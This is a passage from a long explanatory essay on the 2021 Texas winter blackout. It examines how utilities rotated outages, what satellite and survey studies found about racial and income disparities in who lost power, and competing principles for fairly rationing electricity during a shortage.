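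ERCOT's orders on February 15 and 16 ranged from 14 to 28 percent of its peak load. The invented utility could have met even the larger figure with its feeders off about half the time. Real utilities had less eligible load. In ERCOT's 2021 survey, about 35 percent of load was eligible at a winter peak, so a 28 percent cut would keep eligible feeders dark for 48 minutes of each hour. The 35 percent is an average, and a utility with only a quarter of its load eligible could not have met its share of a 28 percent cut without opening protected feeders.

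Utilities' load-shedding plans assumed much smaller and shorter cuts, and ERCOT had skipped its load-shedding drills for that winter because of the pandemic. In *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, Skibell (2021) quoted a spokesperson for Oncor, the Dallas utility, who said the cuts were so large and long that "rotations were prevented". Texas Public Radio (2021) reported that San Antonio had sorted its circuits into three groups: those with frequency relays, those with critical loads such as hospitals and military bases, and the rest. Most of the outages fell on the third group.

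Some of the relay feeders could have helped. In the invented utility they carry a quarter of the load, as Texas requires. Once the utility has cut 5,000 MW elsewhere, they carry half of the remaining 5,000 MW, or 2,500 MW. Meeting the requirement for the remaining load takes 1,250 MW, so the other 1,250 MW could join the rotation. That would raise the eligible load to 6,750 MW and shorten outages from 55 minutes an hour to 44.

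At one utility, relay feeders came to carry more than 60 percent of the load. This kept much of its load out of the rotation. It was also a hazard, because relays that cut far more load than necessary can push the frequency too high. FERC and NERC suggested that utilities use the surplus relay load if they can measure it during the emergency. ERCOT told utilities several times to open relay feeders by hand, from the second of the three blocks. FERC and NERC would have preferred starting with the third block, which trips at the lowest frequency and is the least likely to be needed.

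### Austin on the morning of February 16

Austin Energy, the city's utility, switched off about 200,000 customers at around 2 a.m. on February 15 and told them that this was part of a rolling blackout. Later that day its general manager, Jackie Sargent, said that the same customers might not have power until Tuesday, the Austin Monitor reported. The utility had no other circuits to move the outage to. Sargent later told city officials that rotating it would have put hospitals and public safety sites at risk, according to the Austin Monitor. By Tuesday the utility was warning that it might have to cut even the circuits serving those sites to prevent a collapse of the grid. Sargent called this an "absolute last resort" (McGlinchy, 2021, *Power could get cut to circuits that include hospitals*).

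Skibell and Lee obtained Austin Energy's outage figures by postcode for the morning of February 16, which the utility described as the peak of the crisis. Across the city, 43 percent of customers (219,000 of 512,000) had no power. The share was 8 percent in the downtown postcode, about 480 homes and businesses, and between 62 and 77 percent in two postcodes of neighbouring East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. Gavino Fernandez, who lives in East Austin, spent four days without power in a wood-frame house within sight of the lit towers downtown.

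Austin Energy said it had cut circuits without critical loads, and that some areas have no such loads. Downtown has several, including a medical centre, a Covid-19 care site and City Hall, and the utility said it could not shut down the downtown network without cutting them off too. Offices and flats on that network therefore kept their power. KUT, the city's public radio station, reported in its coverage of the utility's own review of the storm that some neighbourhoods on critical circuits never lost power (KUT, 2021).

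The energy consultant Alison Silverstein called these neighbours freeloaders. They were protected by accident, since nobody had judged their need to be greater than anyone else's. Silverstein added that the pattern wasn't random, because areas without critical loads tend to have more low-income residents, and she thought the same thing had happened across Texas. Natasha Harper-Madison, who represents part of East Austin on the city council, traced the pattern to segregation. A 1928 city plan created a "Negro District" east of downtown, and local elected officials and environmental justice groups blame this history for the lack of critical infrastructure in many poorer, majority Black and Latino areas. A utility can apply the same rule to every feeder and still reproduce the effects of decades-old decisions about where to build hospitals.

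The Austin figures fit this account only in part. Between 89 and 100 percent of customers lost power in a few areas, including wealthy suburbs on the southeastern and southwestern edges of the city. Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant correlation between income and outages across Austin Energy's territory. Some postcodes with hospitals had fewer outages than average, but in others more than half of customers had no power. Sharing a feeder with a hospital seems to have mattered more than wealth, although postcodes are a crude test because circuits cross their boundaries. The figures also cover only one morning, so they don't show whether a household lost power for six hours or four days. Later studies examined race and income across the state with better data.

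Utilities in other cities released less information. Those in Houston and San Antonio declined to give figures by neighbourhood. Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, told legislators that outages had been spread roughly evenly between the historically Black south and historically white north of Dallas, but the company had no breakdown by postcode. Skibell noted at the time that no rule required utilities to report whom they had cut off or why.

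### Smaller circuits and faster meters

Both remedies that experts proposed would let utilities cut power more selectively. The first is to divide feeders with remote-controlled switches, so that a hospital's neighbours can be included in the rotation. Suppose half of the 2,000 MW on the invented utility's critical feeders belongs to ordinary customers. If switches could separate them, the eligible load would rise to 6,500 MW, and under an order to cut 5,000 MW, eligible customers would lose power for 46 minutes an hour instead of 55.

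Austin began dividing circuits after an earlier winter emergency in 2011, and by late 2021 it said that it had doubled their number in a decade, according to KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut* (2021). Yet it could not rotate outages in February 2021, which suggests that where circuits are divided matters more than how many there are, because splitting a circuit that has no critical load does not add to the load that can be rotated.

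Sidney Jackson, the utility's deputy general manager, gave a different reason for smaller circuits. If ERCOT asks for 1 MW and the smallest circuit carries 1.5 MW, the utility has to cut an extra 0.5 MW, or about 100 homes. The excess never has to be more than one circuit's load, though, which is very little compared with an order for hundreds of megawatts. Jackson gave no definite answer when asked whether Austin was now better prepared for a similar storm.

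The City of Austin later reported that Austin Energy was adding to the circuits it could cut by hand, starting with the changes that would add the most in the shortest time. The utility was also urging critical customers to secure their own backup power (Austin Energy, 2022). A hospital that can run on generators for an hour could be considered for rotation, though few utilities would want to rely on that.

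The second remedy is to switch individual homes off and on through their smart meters. The grid researcher Joshua Rhodes proposed that utilities invest in the system behind the meters, which was too slow for this in 2021. FERC and NERC wanted utilities to look at using meter data to find large loads that could safely be disconnected first, such as a factory idle during the cold. They also recommended software that rotates circuits on a timer and displays that show operators how long each circuit has been off. Another suggestion was to tell customers which circuits are protected, so that people without power would understand why their neighbors still had it.

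FERC and NERC wanted utilities to review their rotation plans along these lines before the winter of 2023–24. In December 2022 the recommendation was still with NERC's committees, according to their progress report. Work on the gas facilities went faster, and Texas had adopted a map of the critical ones by April 2022. The state has since required utilities to study how to split their circuits, but it is unclear how many feeders they had divided by 2026, or whether any large utility could rotate an outage meter by meter by then.

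## Studies of who lost power

Outside Austin, researchers had few outage records. The only ones for nearly the whole state came from PowerOutage.US, which collects utilities' own reports and publishes them by county. A Texas county can have millions of residents, so researchers can learn little from a county total about who lost power. If 40 percent of customers in a half-Hispanic county lost power, Hispanic residents might have had most of the outages or hardly any.

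Researchers have used satellite images, records of people's activity and surveys to study who lost power. Most studies found that Black or Hispanic residents, or areas with many minority residents, fared worse than white ones. Their findings on income conflict, and none shows that a utility's choice of feeders caused the gap.

### Measuring the blackout from space

The most detailed statewide study is by Shah and colleagues (2023), *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*. They used images from the Suomi NPP satellite, which records the brightness of the ground once a night in squares about 450 metres across. They compared each populated square's average brightness over the nights of February 15 to 18 with its normal brightness, calculated from the 13 months before the storm.

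Clouds make a square look darker in the images than it is and moonlight makes it look brighter, so the researchers dropped 42 moonlit nights from the baseline and removed cloudy squares from every image. That left a fifth of squares with no usable storm night and more than a quarter with only one. Snow was a bigger problem because it reflects so much light that Texas looked twice as bright during the blackout as it usually does. The researchers estimated how much the snow had brightened each county and corrected for it.

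They then gave each square a z-score, which is its storm brightness minus its normal brightness, divided by the standard deviation of its normal brightness. For example, a square that averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 5 would have a z-score of −1.8 if its storm reading were 11, and −1.4 if it were 13. To decide how low a score should count as an outage, the researchers tried 16 cut-offs and chose −1.6, which produced county totals closest to those of PowerOutage.US. In the example, a reading of 11 would therefore count as an outage, but 13 would not. They counted everyone living in a square with an outage as having lost power, then totaled these people by census block group, an area that typically has fewer than 2,000 residents.

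The method's cut-off was tuned to the county data, so its agreement with those data (a correlation of 0.84) is a weak test. The method also counted 2.76 million customers without power, while PowerOutage.US reported an average of 2.04 million. It passed a simple check in El Paso, where there were few outages and it found only 1.7 percent of customers without power.

Austin and Houston provided independent tests. Across 51 Austin postcodes, the estimated number of customers without power correlated at 0.94 with Austin Energy's own count. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers multiplied their estimated share for each postcode by the utility's customer total, so populous postcodes tend to have high numbers in both counts regardless of the satellite data. The citywide result is more reassuring. The method estimated that 36 percent of customers were without power,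 compared with 40 percent in the city's own review.

The researchers checked the satellite method in Houston against data for the night of February 16 from GridMetrics, a company with more than 10,000 voltage sensors in the area. When the method marked a square kilometre as dark, the sensors confirmed an outage 88.8 percent of the time (its precision). It found 73.4 percent of the square kilometres that had an outage (its recall). The missed outages would distort the racial comparison only if they were more common in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others. The researchers found almost no correlation between the method's errors and race or income, but they checked this by county, which can't rule out a bias between neighbourhoods of the same city.

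### Race and income in the satellite data

Shah and colleagues sorted block groups into five bands by their share of minority residents, meaning anyone other than non-Hispanic white people. In the band with the lowest share, 18 to 19 percent of people lost power, compared with 33 percent in the band with the highest. When they sorted the block groups by income instead, 22 to 24 percent of people lost power in every band.

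Outages were concentrated in southern and eastern Texas, where more minority residents live, so the racial gap could partly reflect geography. The researchers fitted statistical models that hold other factors constant, two of which compare block groups only within the same county. In one of these, the odds of losing power rose by about 1 percent for each percentage point of minority share. At that rate, a block group with an 18.5 percent chance of an outage would have about a 27 percent chance if its minority share were 50 points higher.

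The estimate for race changed a good deal when the models compared areas within counties, so part of the statewide gap exists because minority Texans more often live in the counties that had the most outages. A utility's choice of feeders could more plausibly explain the gap that remains within counties. But the pattern was patchy even within Harris County, which includes Houston, where badly affected block groups lay among others with a similar share of minority residents and hardly any outages. Switching off whole feeders would produce this pattern when seen from above, but so would scattered storm damage.

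In the same model, the odds of an outage rose by 7.8 percent for every extra $10,000 of median household income. This is compatible with outage rates being flat across income levels before controls. Areas with more minority residents tend to be poorer and had more outages, which by itself would give poorer areas a higher outage rate. Since their rate was not higher, richer areas must have had more outages than poorer ones with a similar racial make-up.

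In a more complex model, income appeared to matter mainly where few residents were white. Wealthy, high-minority areas had a predicted 70 to 80 percent chance of an outage, compared with 30 to 35 percent for wealthy, predominantly white areas. Among low-income areas, race made little difference. The 70 to 80 percent estimate is more than twice the average for all high-minority areas, and probably few block groups are both wealthy and high-minority, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

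Having a hospital, police or fire station, or water plant in a block group lowered the odds of an outage by about 16 percent, which would reduce a 24 percent chance to about 21 percent. The racial gap remained in models that accounted for these facilities, so their presence doesn't explain it there. But block groups are an imprecise guide to who shares a feeder with a hospital, because the hospital's feeder can run into neighbouring block groups and other feeders may supply most of the homes in its own. The accidental protection of customers who share a hospital's feeder, as in Austin, could therefore lower their odds of an outage by much more than 16 percent without showing up in these data.

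### Why the first estimate was larger

*Frozen Out in Texas*, a 2021 working paper by the same four researchers (Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues), reported that 47 percent of people in high-minority areas lost power, compared with 10 to 11 percent in predominantly white areas. That is a more than fourfold difference, while the 2023 figures differ by a factor of less than two.

| | 2021 working paper | 2023 article |
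|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | Six monthly averages | 13 months of nightly images |
| Cut-off for an outage | −2, assumed | −1.6, fitted to county data |
| Snow correction | One ratio for each snowy county | Regression for each snowy county |
| Correlation with county outage counts | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Customers without power | 3.1 million | 2.76 million |
| Lost power, high-minority areas | 47% | 33% |
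| Lost power, predominantly white areas | 10–11% | 18–19% |

Neither paper explains the change, but the working paper contains clues. Carvallo and colleagues noted that their method tended "to produce more extremes". It worked well in counties where most customers had lost power and less well in counties with moderate outages. A method that pushes estimates towards the extremes will exaggerate any real difference between two groups of areas.

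The first snow correction may also have widened the racial gap. It divided the brightness of every square in a snowy county by the amount the whole county had brightened since January, which returned the county's total light to its January level. A county with widespread outages should have come out below that level, so the correction probably hid some outages. This would have widened the gap if the snowier counties also had a larger share of white residents, but neither paper reports whether they did.

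The 2023 estimate is better because it agrees more closely with the county counts and has two independent checks. The racial gap shrank but remained after the change of method. The income gap among high-minority areas reversed. In the working paper, poor areas in this group were 20 percent more likely to lose power than wealthy ones, but in the article the wealthy areas were more likely to lose it.

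In the working paper, predominantly white block groups in poor and middle-income areas had more than four times as many critical facilities per 1,000 people as those with more minority residents. This supports Alison Silverstein's point that critical loads are not randomly located. But having a facility nearby seemed to make even less difference than in the later article, lowering the odds of a blackout by at most 6 percent.

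### What residents reported

Surveys can measure how long an outage lasted, which a satellite that passes once a night can't. In March 2021 the Hobby School of Public Affairs at the University of Houston ran an online survey of 1,500 adults in the counties served by ERCOT. *The Winter Storm of 2021*, the school's report on the survey, states that 69 percent lost power at some point in the week of the storm. The share was 66 percent for Anglos (non-Hispanic white people), 69 percent for Latinos and 76 percent for African Americans. Shah and colleagues cite 72 percent for minority respondents, but combining the school's figures for Latinos and African Americans, weighted by their shares of the survey population, gives about 71 percent.

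These shares are far higher than the satellite estimates because they include anyone who lost power at any time that week, while the satellite method mainly detects areas that stayed dark for long periods. If most people lost power at some point but some got it back much sooner than others, a survey that records only whether they lost it will understate the inequality.

The surveys disagree about how much outage lengths differed between racial and ethnic groups. In the Hobby School's results, Anglos who lost power were without it for 41 hours on average, Latinos for 44 and African Americans for 37. If people who kept their power are counted as zero hours, the averages are roughly 27, 30 and 28, which are nearly equal.

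Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, found a large racial disparity in how long households went without power. They surveyed residents of eight Texas metropolitan areas by telephone, in English and Spanish, and analysed answers from 753 households. After controlling for income, housing and other factors, they estimated that households headed by a Black person went 58.6 hours without power, compared with 34.8 hours for those headed by a non-Hispanic white person. Households with children had longer outages than those without, at 45.7 hours against 34.3. Renters also appeared to have longer outages than owners, but that result weakened in some of the checks.

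The telephone survey's analysis is stronger because the Hobby School's averages don't adjust for other differences between the groups. But only 81 households in the telephone survey had a Black householder, and respondents were recalling events from five months earlier. One respondent reported 504 hours without power, or three weeks. The racial difference persisted when the researchers removed such extreme answers.

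The National Center for Disaster Preparedness's *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023) describes a study by Flores and colleagues at Columbia and Stanford, published in the *Journal of Exposure Science & Environmental Epidemiology* (2022). The study found that Black respondents had 1.7 times the odds of white respondents of going at least 24 hours in a row without power. It also compared counties and, according to Grineski and colleagues, found that those with more severe outages had greater concentrations of Hispanic residents. Yet the telephone survey found no significant difference between Hispanic and white households. Both findings can be true, because a county with many Hispanic residents can have long outages that affect all its residents alike.

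Similar outages can also do unequal harm. In the Hobby School's survey, 15 percent of respondents said the outages had adversely affected a family member who relied on powered medical equipment. The figure was 11 percent for Anglos, 17 percent for Latinos and 19 percent for African Americans.

Where people lived made a bigger difference than race in the Hobby School's data. *Local Electricity Utility Provider Performance During the 2021 Winter Storm* reports that 90 percent of respondents in CenterPoint's area lost power, compared with 55 percent in Oncor's. ERCOT's orders can't explain this gap on their own, because they give every utility the same percentage to cut. If CenterPoint had spread the outages across more of its customers, each outage should have been shorter. But the school's summary, *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, gives an average of 49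 hours for Harris County residents who lost power, compared with 42 for the whole survey. More storm damage or fewer feeders available to cut would fit better, but the survey data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The school also asked whether utilities had carried out the cuts in respondents' areas equitably. It reports the share who thought they had not as 78 percent in its summary but 70 percent in its detailed results. The lower figure is almost certainly right. When the school split the answers by type of electricity market and by whether people had lost power, disagreement was no higher than 76 percent in any group, so the total can't be 78. The question measures opinion, and people's opinions did not simply follow their exposure to outages. Among electric cooperatives' customers, 85 percent lost power, almost as high a share as among CenterPoint's. But 52 percent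 of the cooperative customers who lost power thought the cuts were equitable, compared with 23 percent of CenterPoint's.

### Why the studies disagree on income

Several studies contradict the satellite results on income. One reason is that they measured something different.

Nejat, Solitare and colleagues (2022), in *Equitable Community Resilience*, studied counties between February 18 and 21, when about a tenth of the outages remained. They divided the number of customers still without power in each county by the number at the county's worst point. Counties with higher incomes, and those with a larger share of non-Hispanic white residents, had a smaller share of their outages left to restore. In a longer version of the paper, the link with white share is only borderline significant, though in a fuller model, a larger Hispanic share is also associated with slower restoration. By noon on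 February 20, more than 99.6 percent of the households that had lost power in wealthy Collin County, north of Dallas, had it back, compared with less than half in Nacogdoches County, among the poorest in the state.

ERCOT ended its load shedding just before midnight on February 17. The remaining outages must have come mostly from storm damage and slow reconnection, so the county results concern repairs and have little bearing on whose power utilities chose to cut.

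The same researchers also studied census tracts, which are larger than block groups, in Harris County. They used computer vision software to convert satellite images from February 7 and 16 to black and white, then counted how many more black squares each tract had during the storm. They tried four cut-offs for calling a tract dark and chose one partly because it gave the most statistically significant differences. Choosing a cut-off this way makes chance findings more likely. The difference in Hispanic share was significant only at the chosen cut-off, and the difference in Black share was not significant at any of them. Dark tracts had significantly lower incomes at all four cut-offs, which makes that result more credible. They differed most in housing, with more apartment blocks and fewer owner-occupied homes.

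Lee and colleagues, in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, used very low population activity to identify outages in Harris County. They classed 106 of 786 tracts as significantly affected. The median income in those tracts was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and the median Black share of the population was 20 percent, compared with 12 percent. Since 91 percent of the county's residents lost power at some point, the study identifies only the extreme cases. Low activity can also mean that people had left, as about a fifth of Texans who lost power and heat did.

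| Study | What it measured | What it found for poorer areas or households |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, before controls | Darkness on storm nights, statewide | No clear difference |
| Shah and colleagues, with controls | Darkness on storm nights, statewide | Fewer outages |
| Nejat and colleagues, counties | Outages remaining on February 18–21 | Slower restoration |
| Nejat and colleagues, tracts | Dimming on February 16, Harris County | More outages |
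| Lee and colleagues | Very low activity, Harris County | More outages |
| Grineski and colleagues | Hours without power, eight metropolitan areas | No clear difference |

The two Harris County studies compare average incomes in affected tracts and other tracts without controlling for race. If poorer tracts there also have more Black and Hispanic residents, an income gap may partly reflect a racial gap. Results from one county also may not hold for the whole state. Together, the studies give no good reason to think that Texas utilities cut off poorer customers first, but they suggest that poorer places waited longer for repairs.

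### Shed on purpose or broken by the storm

Satellite images don't show whether an operator opened a feeder or ice brought it down. Households often can't tell either, and PowerOutage.US counts both as outages. So even a perfect map of who lost power wouldn't show how much of the racial gap came from load shedding.

Shah and colleagues chose not to offer a causal explanation. They suggest that some areas may have had older or less well-maintained lines, that failures on the high-voltage network may have affected some counties more than others, and that utilities may have been biased in deciding whom to disconnect. Their models are missing something important, since being on the ERCOT grid raised the odds of an outage as much as threefold in one model but lowered them by about 35 percent once they compared areas within the same county.

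Hurricanes offer a useful comparison because wind and flooding cause most of the outages and nobody has to ration supply. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (2026) used the same kind of satellite data for 30 Atlantic storms and found disparities that appeared before restoration began. An earlier study of weather-related outages in three states had attributed much of the racial disparity to the restoration process. The hurricane paper suggests that lasting features of energy systems may be responsible, but cautions that satellites record street and commercial lighting as well as homes. If such gaps appear when no control room is choosing feeders, the gap in Texas doesn't by itself show that utilities chose unfairly, though load shedding could have added to an existing inequality.

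Utilities said at the time that they had been protecting hospitals and other crucial sites. Oncor spokesperson Kerri Dunn told Skibell that the location of controlled outages depended on various technical factors, and denied that wealthy Dallas neighbourhoods had kept their power. The satellite results on income are consistent with her denial, but they cover the whole state and don't test Dallas separately. Even a neutral technical rule can have unequal effects, as Austin's critical circuits suggested. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, complained of a "severe lack of regulation, oversight and accountability" in how utilities make these decisions.

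Utilities' own records could settle much of this. A log of when each feeder lost power, and whether an operator or a fault disconnected it, would distinguish load shedding from damage. Combined with census data and the list of protected feeders, it would show whether minority neighbourhoods were more likely to be on feeders that could be cut, and whether operators kept those feeders off longer than other eligible ones. Testing an AI controller for disparity would require the same records. But utility outage data are generally proprietary, and researchers who have obtained them have usually had to keep them confidential.

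## Theories of how to share a shortage

Utility logs could show whose power an operator cut and for how long, but somebody would still have to decide which pattern is fair. Current practice already mixes several answers. ERCOT gives every utility the same percentage cut, rotating outages give customers equal turns, critical-load lists protect people in need, and some industrial customers accept payment to be cut first. These rules can lead to very different decisions about whose power to cut.

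Suppose a utility has three feeders, each drawing a steady 10 MW, and is 10 MW short for six hours. It has to keep one feeder off at any given time, which leaves 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unserved. Customers lose an average of $5,000 per unserved MWh on the housing feeder, which supplies mostly homes, $8,000 on the clinic feeder, which includes a dialysis clinic, and $20,000 on the office feeder.

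| Rule | Housing feeder off | Clinic feeder off | Office feeder off | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total loss | 6 hours | 0 | 0 | $300,000 |
| Equal turns | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | $660,000 |
| Spare the clinic, equal turns for the rest | 3 hours | 0 | 3 hours | $750,000 |
| Equal money loss on each feeder | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 0.8 hours | $480,000 |
| Least loss, but no feeder off for over 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0 | $360,000 |

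### Least total loss

The value of lost load is the estimated harm, in money, from each unit of electricity not supplied. A utility that wants the smallest total loss cuts the feeders with the lowest value first, so here the housing feeder stays off for all six hours.

The main argument for minimising the loss is that equal turns would cost $360,000 more without producing any extra electricity. Minimising the loss costs the housing feeder's customers $200,000 more than equal turns would, but saves customers on the other two feeders a total of $560,000. Those customers could compensate the housing feeder's customers in full and still be $360,000 better off, but the ranking doesn't require them to. Without compensation, the same households bear the whole shortage, and they will bear the next one too, because their place in the ranking hasn't changed.

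The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the values it uses. Great Britain uses a single value for all customers, based on an interruption of average duration, according to the research company Impact Research. *The Value of Lost Load*, a project summary from the British network company Electricity North West, describes impacts that vary with season, time of day, customer type and the customer's load. The project investigated whether one value was still appropriate for households and small businesses.

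Duration matters most in a disaster like the one in Texas. Suppose the housing feeder's loss doubles to $10,000 per MWh after three hours, as homes get cold. Keeping it off for all six hours would now cost $450,000, while moving the outage to the clinic feeder halfway through would cost $390,000, so minimising the loss leads to a kind of rotation. Some of the conflict between least loss and equal turns therefore comes from the simplifying assumption that the sixth hour without power is no worse than the first.

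Averages can also hide the customers who would lose the most. If the clinic draws 1 percent of its feeder's load and loses $100,000 per MWh, while everyone else on the feeder loses $5,000, the feeder's average is only $5,950. The clinic would have to lose $305,000 per MWh to raise the average to the $8,000 in the example.

More detailed values would reduce such errors, but they would also direct the cuts more precisely at the customers assigned the lowest values. Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues describe the choice as "a trade-off between efficiency and equity" in *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions*.

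### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

Researchers can estimate the value of lost load (VOLL) by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, by asking what compensation they would accept for one, or by adding up what an outage costs them. In a study meant to inform the British energy regulator Ofgem, the consultancy Reckon treats these as separate quantities and complains of "abuse of the term VOLL".

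Willingness to pay depends partly on income. Two households might have identical homes and heaters, but one earns $20,000 a year and would pay at most $20 to avoid a four-hour outage, while the other earns $200,000 and would pay $100. Measured by willingness to pay, avoiding the outage is worth five times as much for the richer household, although both homes get equally cold. A feeder ranking based on this measure would tend to cut power to poorer neighbourhoods first, even if it didn't use income data.

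One traditional answer from economists is that electricity should go where it prevents the largest loss, and that governments should address poverty through taxes and benefits, which do so at lower cost than misallocating power. This is reasonable if the transfers happen, but whoever runs the grid can't make them, and payments that arrive after a winter outage don't keep people warm during it.

Another approach is to ask households how much compensation they would accept for an outage, since their budgets don't cap what they can demand. Income still influences the answers somewhat, because $100 means more to a poor household and may be enough for it to accept being cut off. Great Britain uses one value for all households, which removes the bias between rich and poor but doesn't reflect differences in harm.

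Some economists weight the answers by income. In the example, the poorer household would give up 0.1 percent of its annual income and the richer one 0.05 percent, so dividing by income makes the poorer household's claim count twice as much. Choosing the weights is a moral judgement, and so is using none, which treats a dollar as equally important to everybody.

### Paying for a place in the queue

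Customers usually know more than a utility does about what they would lose in an outage. Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, proposed using that knowledge by letting each customer choose from a menu of contracts, each with a price and a place in the order of cuts. The prices that lead customers to choose efficiently equal what they would expect to pay for comparable service in a spot market, where the price changes from moment to moment with supply and demand.

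If each feeder in the example is one customer and everyone knows the shortage is coming, a spot price between $5,000 and $8,000 per MWh would lead the housing customer to drop out and the other two to stay. At $6,000, protection for the six hours costs $360,000. The office customer buys it to avoid losing $1.2 million, and the clinic customer buys it to avoid losing $480,000. The housing customer declines because it would lose only $300,000. The utility collects $720,000 and refunds $240,000 to each of the three.

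| Feeder | Cost under equal turns | Net cost under priority service |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Clinic | $160,000 | $120,000 |
| Office | $400,000 | $120,000 |

Everyone does better in this example. Chao and Wilson showed more generally that priority service leaves every customer better off than random rationing if the utility refunds the excess revenue equally. Without the refund, the clinic feeder would pay $360,000 for protection, more than twice what it loses under equal turns, and the housing feeder would lose three times as much as it does now.

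A menu of priority classes can be short. *Coarse Matching*, by McAfee, proves that under standard assumptions about how values and supply are distributed, two classes achieve at least half the gain over random cuts that an unlimited number would. In the simplest case, customers' values and their chances of getting power are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer's benefit is the product of the two. Random matching gives an average benefit of ½ × ½, or 1/4. Perfect matching, which gives the best chances to the customers with the highest values, averages 1/3. With two classes, the lower half averages ¼ × ¼ and the upper half ¾ × ¾, so the overall average is 5/16. That is a gain of 1/16 out of a possible 1/12, or 75 percent. The result depends on the assumptions, and McAfee also constructs a case with extreme values in which two classes capture almost none of the gain.

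Income is a problem here too, and a more visible one, because a household may choose the cheap contract when it can't afford the better one but still needs heat. An equal refund helps, since it effectively pays poorer customers to be cut off first, and some of them may prefer the money. This is easier to justify for a two-hour outage in spring than for a freeze lasting days, when the household may have sold priority it didn't know it would need. A regulator could limit the scheme to short outages, or give medically dependent customers the top priority class for free.

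Customers' needs also change after they sign. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that priority service can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market if preferences are stable. Home batteries make preferences less stable. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) gives the example of a household that generates its own power and values the grid less when its battery is full than late in a long spell with little wind or sun.

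The same paper argues that planners who assess whether a grid will have enough power should report the expected shortfall for each class of customer, because a single figure describes a representative customer "who does not exist".

In practice, a utility that switches whole feeders can't sell different priorities to neighbours on the same feeder, which is one reason existing schemes mostly involve large industrial customers.

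### Equal turns and lotteries

Cutting power to customers in equal turns requires no estimate of anyone's loss. Customers who pay the same tariff seem to have the same claim to supply, and residents can check whether the utility kept to the rota by timing their outages. Equal turns also leave less to lobby over.

McAfee objects that rolling blackouts hit most customers "without regard to the social or private importance of their electricity use". In the example, equal turns produce a larger total loss than the least-loss rule, and the office feeder's $400,000 loss is more than any feeder loses under that rule.

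A defender of equal turns can reply that utilities rarely have such reliable estimates. If the utility knew that the three values were $5,000, $8,000 and $20,000 per MWh but not which feeder had which, every plan, including equal turns, would have the same expected cost of $660,000 (60 MWh at an average of $11,000). Equal turns cost an extra $360,000 when the utility has reliable information and ignores it, but much less when its estimates are poor. The defender could add that an office's lost revenue and a cold bedroom are different kinds of harm, even though the survey put them on one scale.

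A lottery gives customers an equal chance of losing power instead of equal outages. It suits a shortage too short to divide, such as a half-hour one, when one feeder has to take the whole cut. In the six-hour example, a utility could draw one feeder and leave it off throughout. The expected loss would again be $660,000, but the actual loss would be $300,000, $480,000 or $1.2 million, depending on the draw. Taking turns is better if harm grows with duration. Long outages for a few customers can be better if each restart is costly, as it is for some factories.

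A lottery also takes a long time to even out. Over 30 shortages, each feeder would lose the draw ten times on average, but one could easily lose 13 times and another seven. A utility that keeps a record of outages can avoid this by cutting whichever feeder has gone longest without one.

### Protection by need

A rule based on need ranks customers by what would happen to them without power, regardless of how much they would pay to keep it. The best argument for such a rule is that compensation can make up for an afternoon's lost trade but can't repair some harms, such as a death.

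Sparing the clinic feeder and giving the other two equal turns costs $750,000, the most of any rule in the first table. Of that, $450,000 comes from sharing the cuts equally between the other two feeders, not from protecting the clinic. If the utility spared the clinic and then minimised the loss, it would cut the housing feeder for six hours at a cost of $300,000, as it would have done without the protection. Protecting a feeder raises the smallest possible loss only when that feeder would otherwise have been among the cheapest to cut.

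The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as need, often with poor information. Klass and Owen (2026) recount in *Allocating Electricity* how American gas regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. Pipeline companies had long sold cheaper, interruptible contracts, mainly to industrial customers. At first, interruptions were so rare that the service was almost guaranteed for much of the year. When gas ran short in 1970, these customers lost supply first, sometimes for months. By 1972 the pipelines had no interruptible contracts left to cut and began cutting customers who had paid for a firm supply.

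The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, told the pipelines to submit plans for sharing the shortage. Some proposed equal percentage cuts, and others proposed ranking customers by how they used the gas. In 1973 the commission chose the ranking, citing "human need, consumer protection, and safety". Homes and small businesses had the highest priority, followed by industrial and commercial customers with firm contracts, and then interruptible customers, among whom the largest users were cut first. A pipeline had to cut off each class completely before it cut any gas to the class above it.

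Courts generally accepted that the commission could rank customers by use, but they repeatedly rejected its method because it assumed, without evidence, that interruptible customers could switch to other fuels or were supplying less important uses. An electricity regulator could make the same mistake by assuming that every hospital has a working generator, or that no ordinary house contains a ventilator. The remedy is to use few categories and have somebody check the facts, rather than to adopt a new principle.

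After Congress began to deregulate gas prices in 1978, federal policy returned to allocating gas by contract. FERC now holds that pipeline capacity should go to the customers who value it most. In emergencies such as dangerous weather, states can still override contracts to protect particular uses on the basis of need, and Texas has rules for doing so. Klass and Owen use the contractual approach as a model for supplying data centres.

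### Helping the worst-off first

The leximin rule makes the worst-off person's position as good as possible, then the second worst-off person's, and so on. It ranks two plans by sorting the outcomes in each from lowest to highest and choosing the plan with the higher number at the first place where they differ. In the example, equal turns give the three feeders four hours of power each, while the least-loss plan gives them zero, six and six. Both plans provide 12 hours in total, but leximin ranks equal turns higher because the worst-off feeder gets four hours instead of none.

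*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to household electricity. Each household needs a fixed amount of power and gets no benefit from less. The utility can connect any group of households whose total demand fits the supply, as long as the lines linking them to the power station pass only through connected households. Each household's outcome is the share of time it has power.

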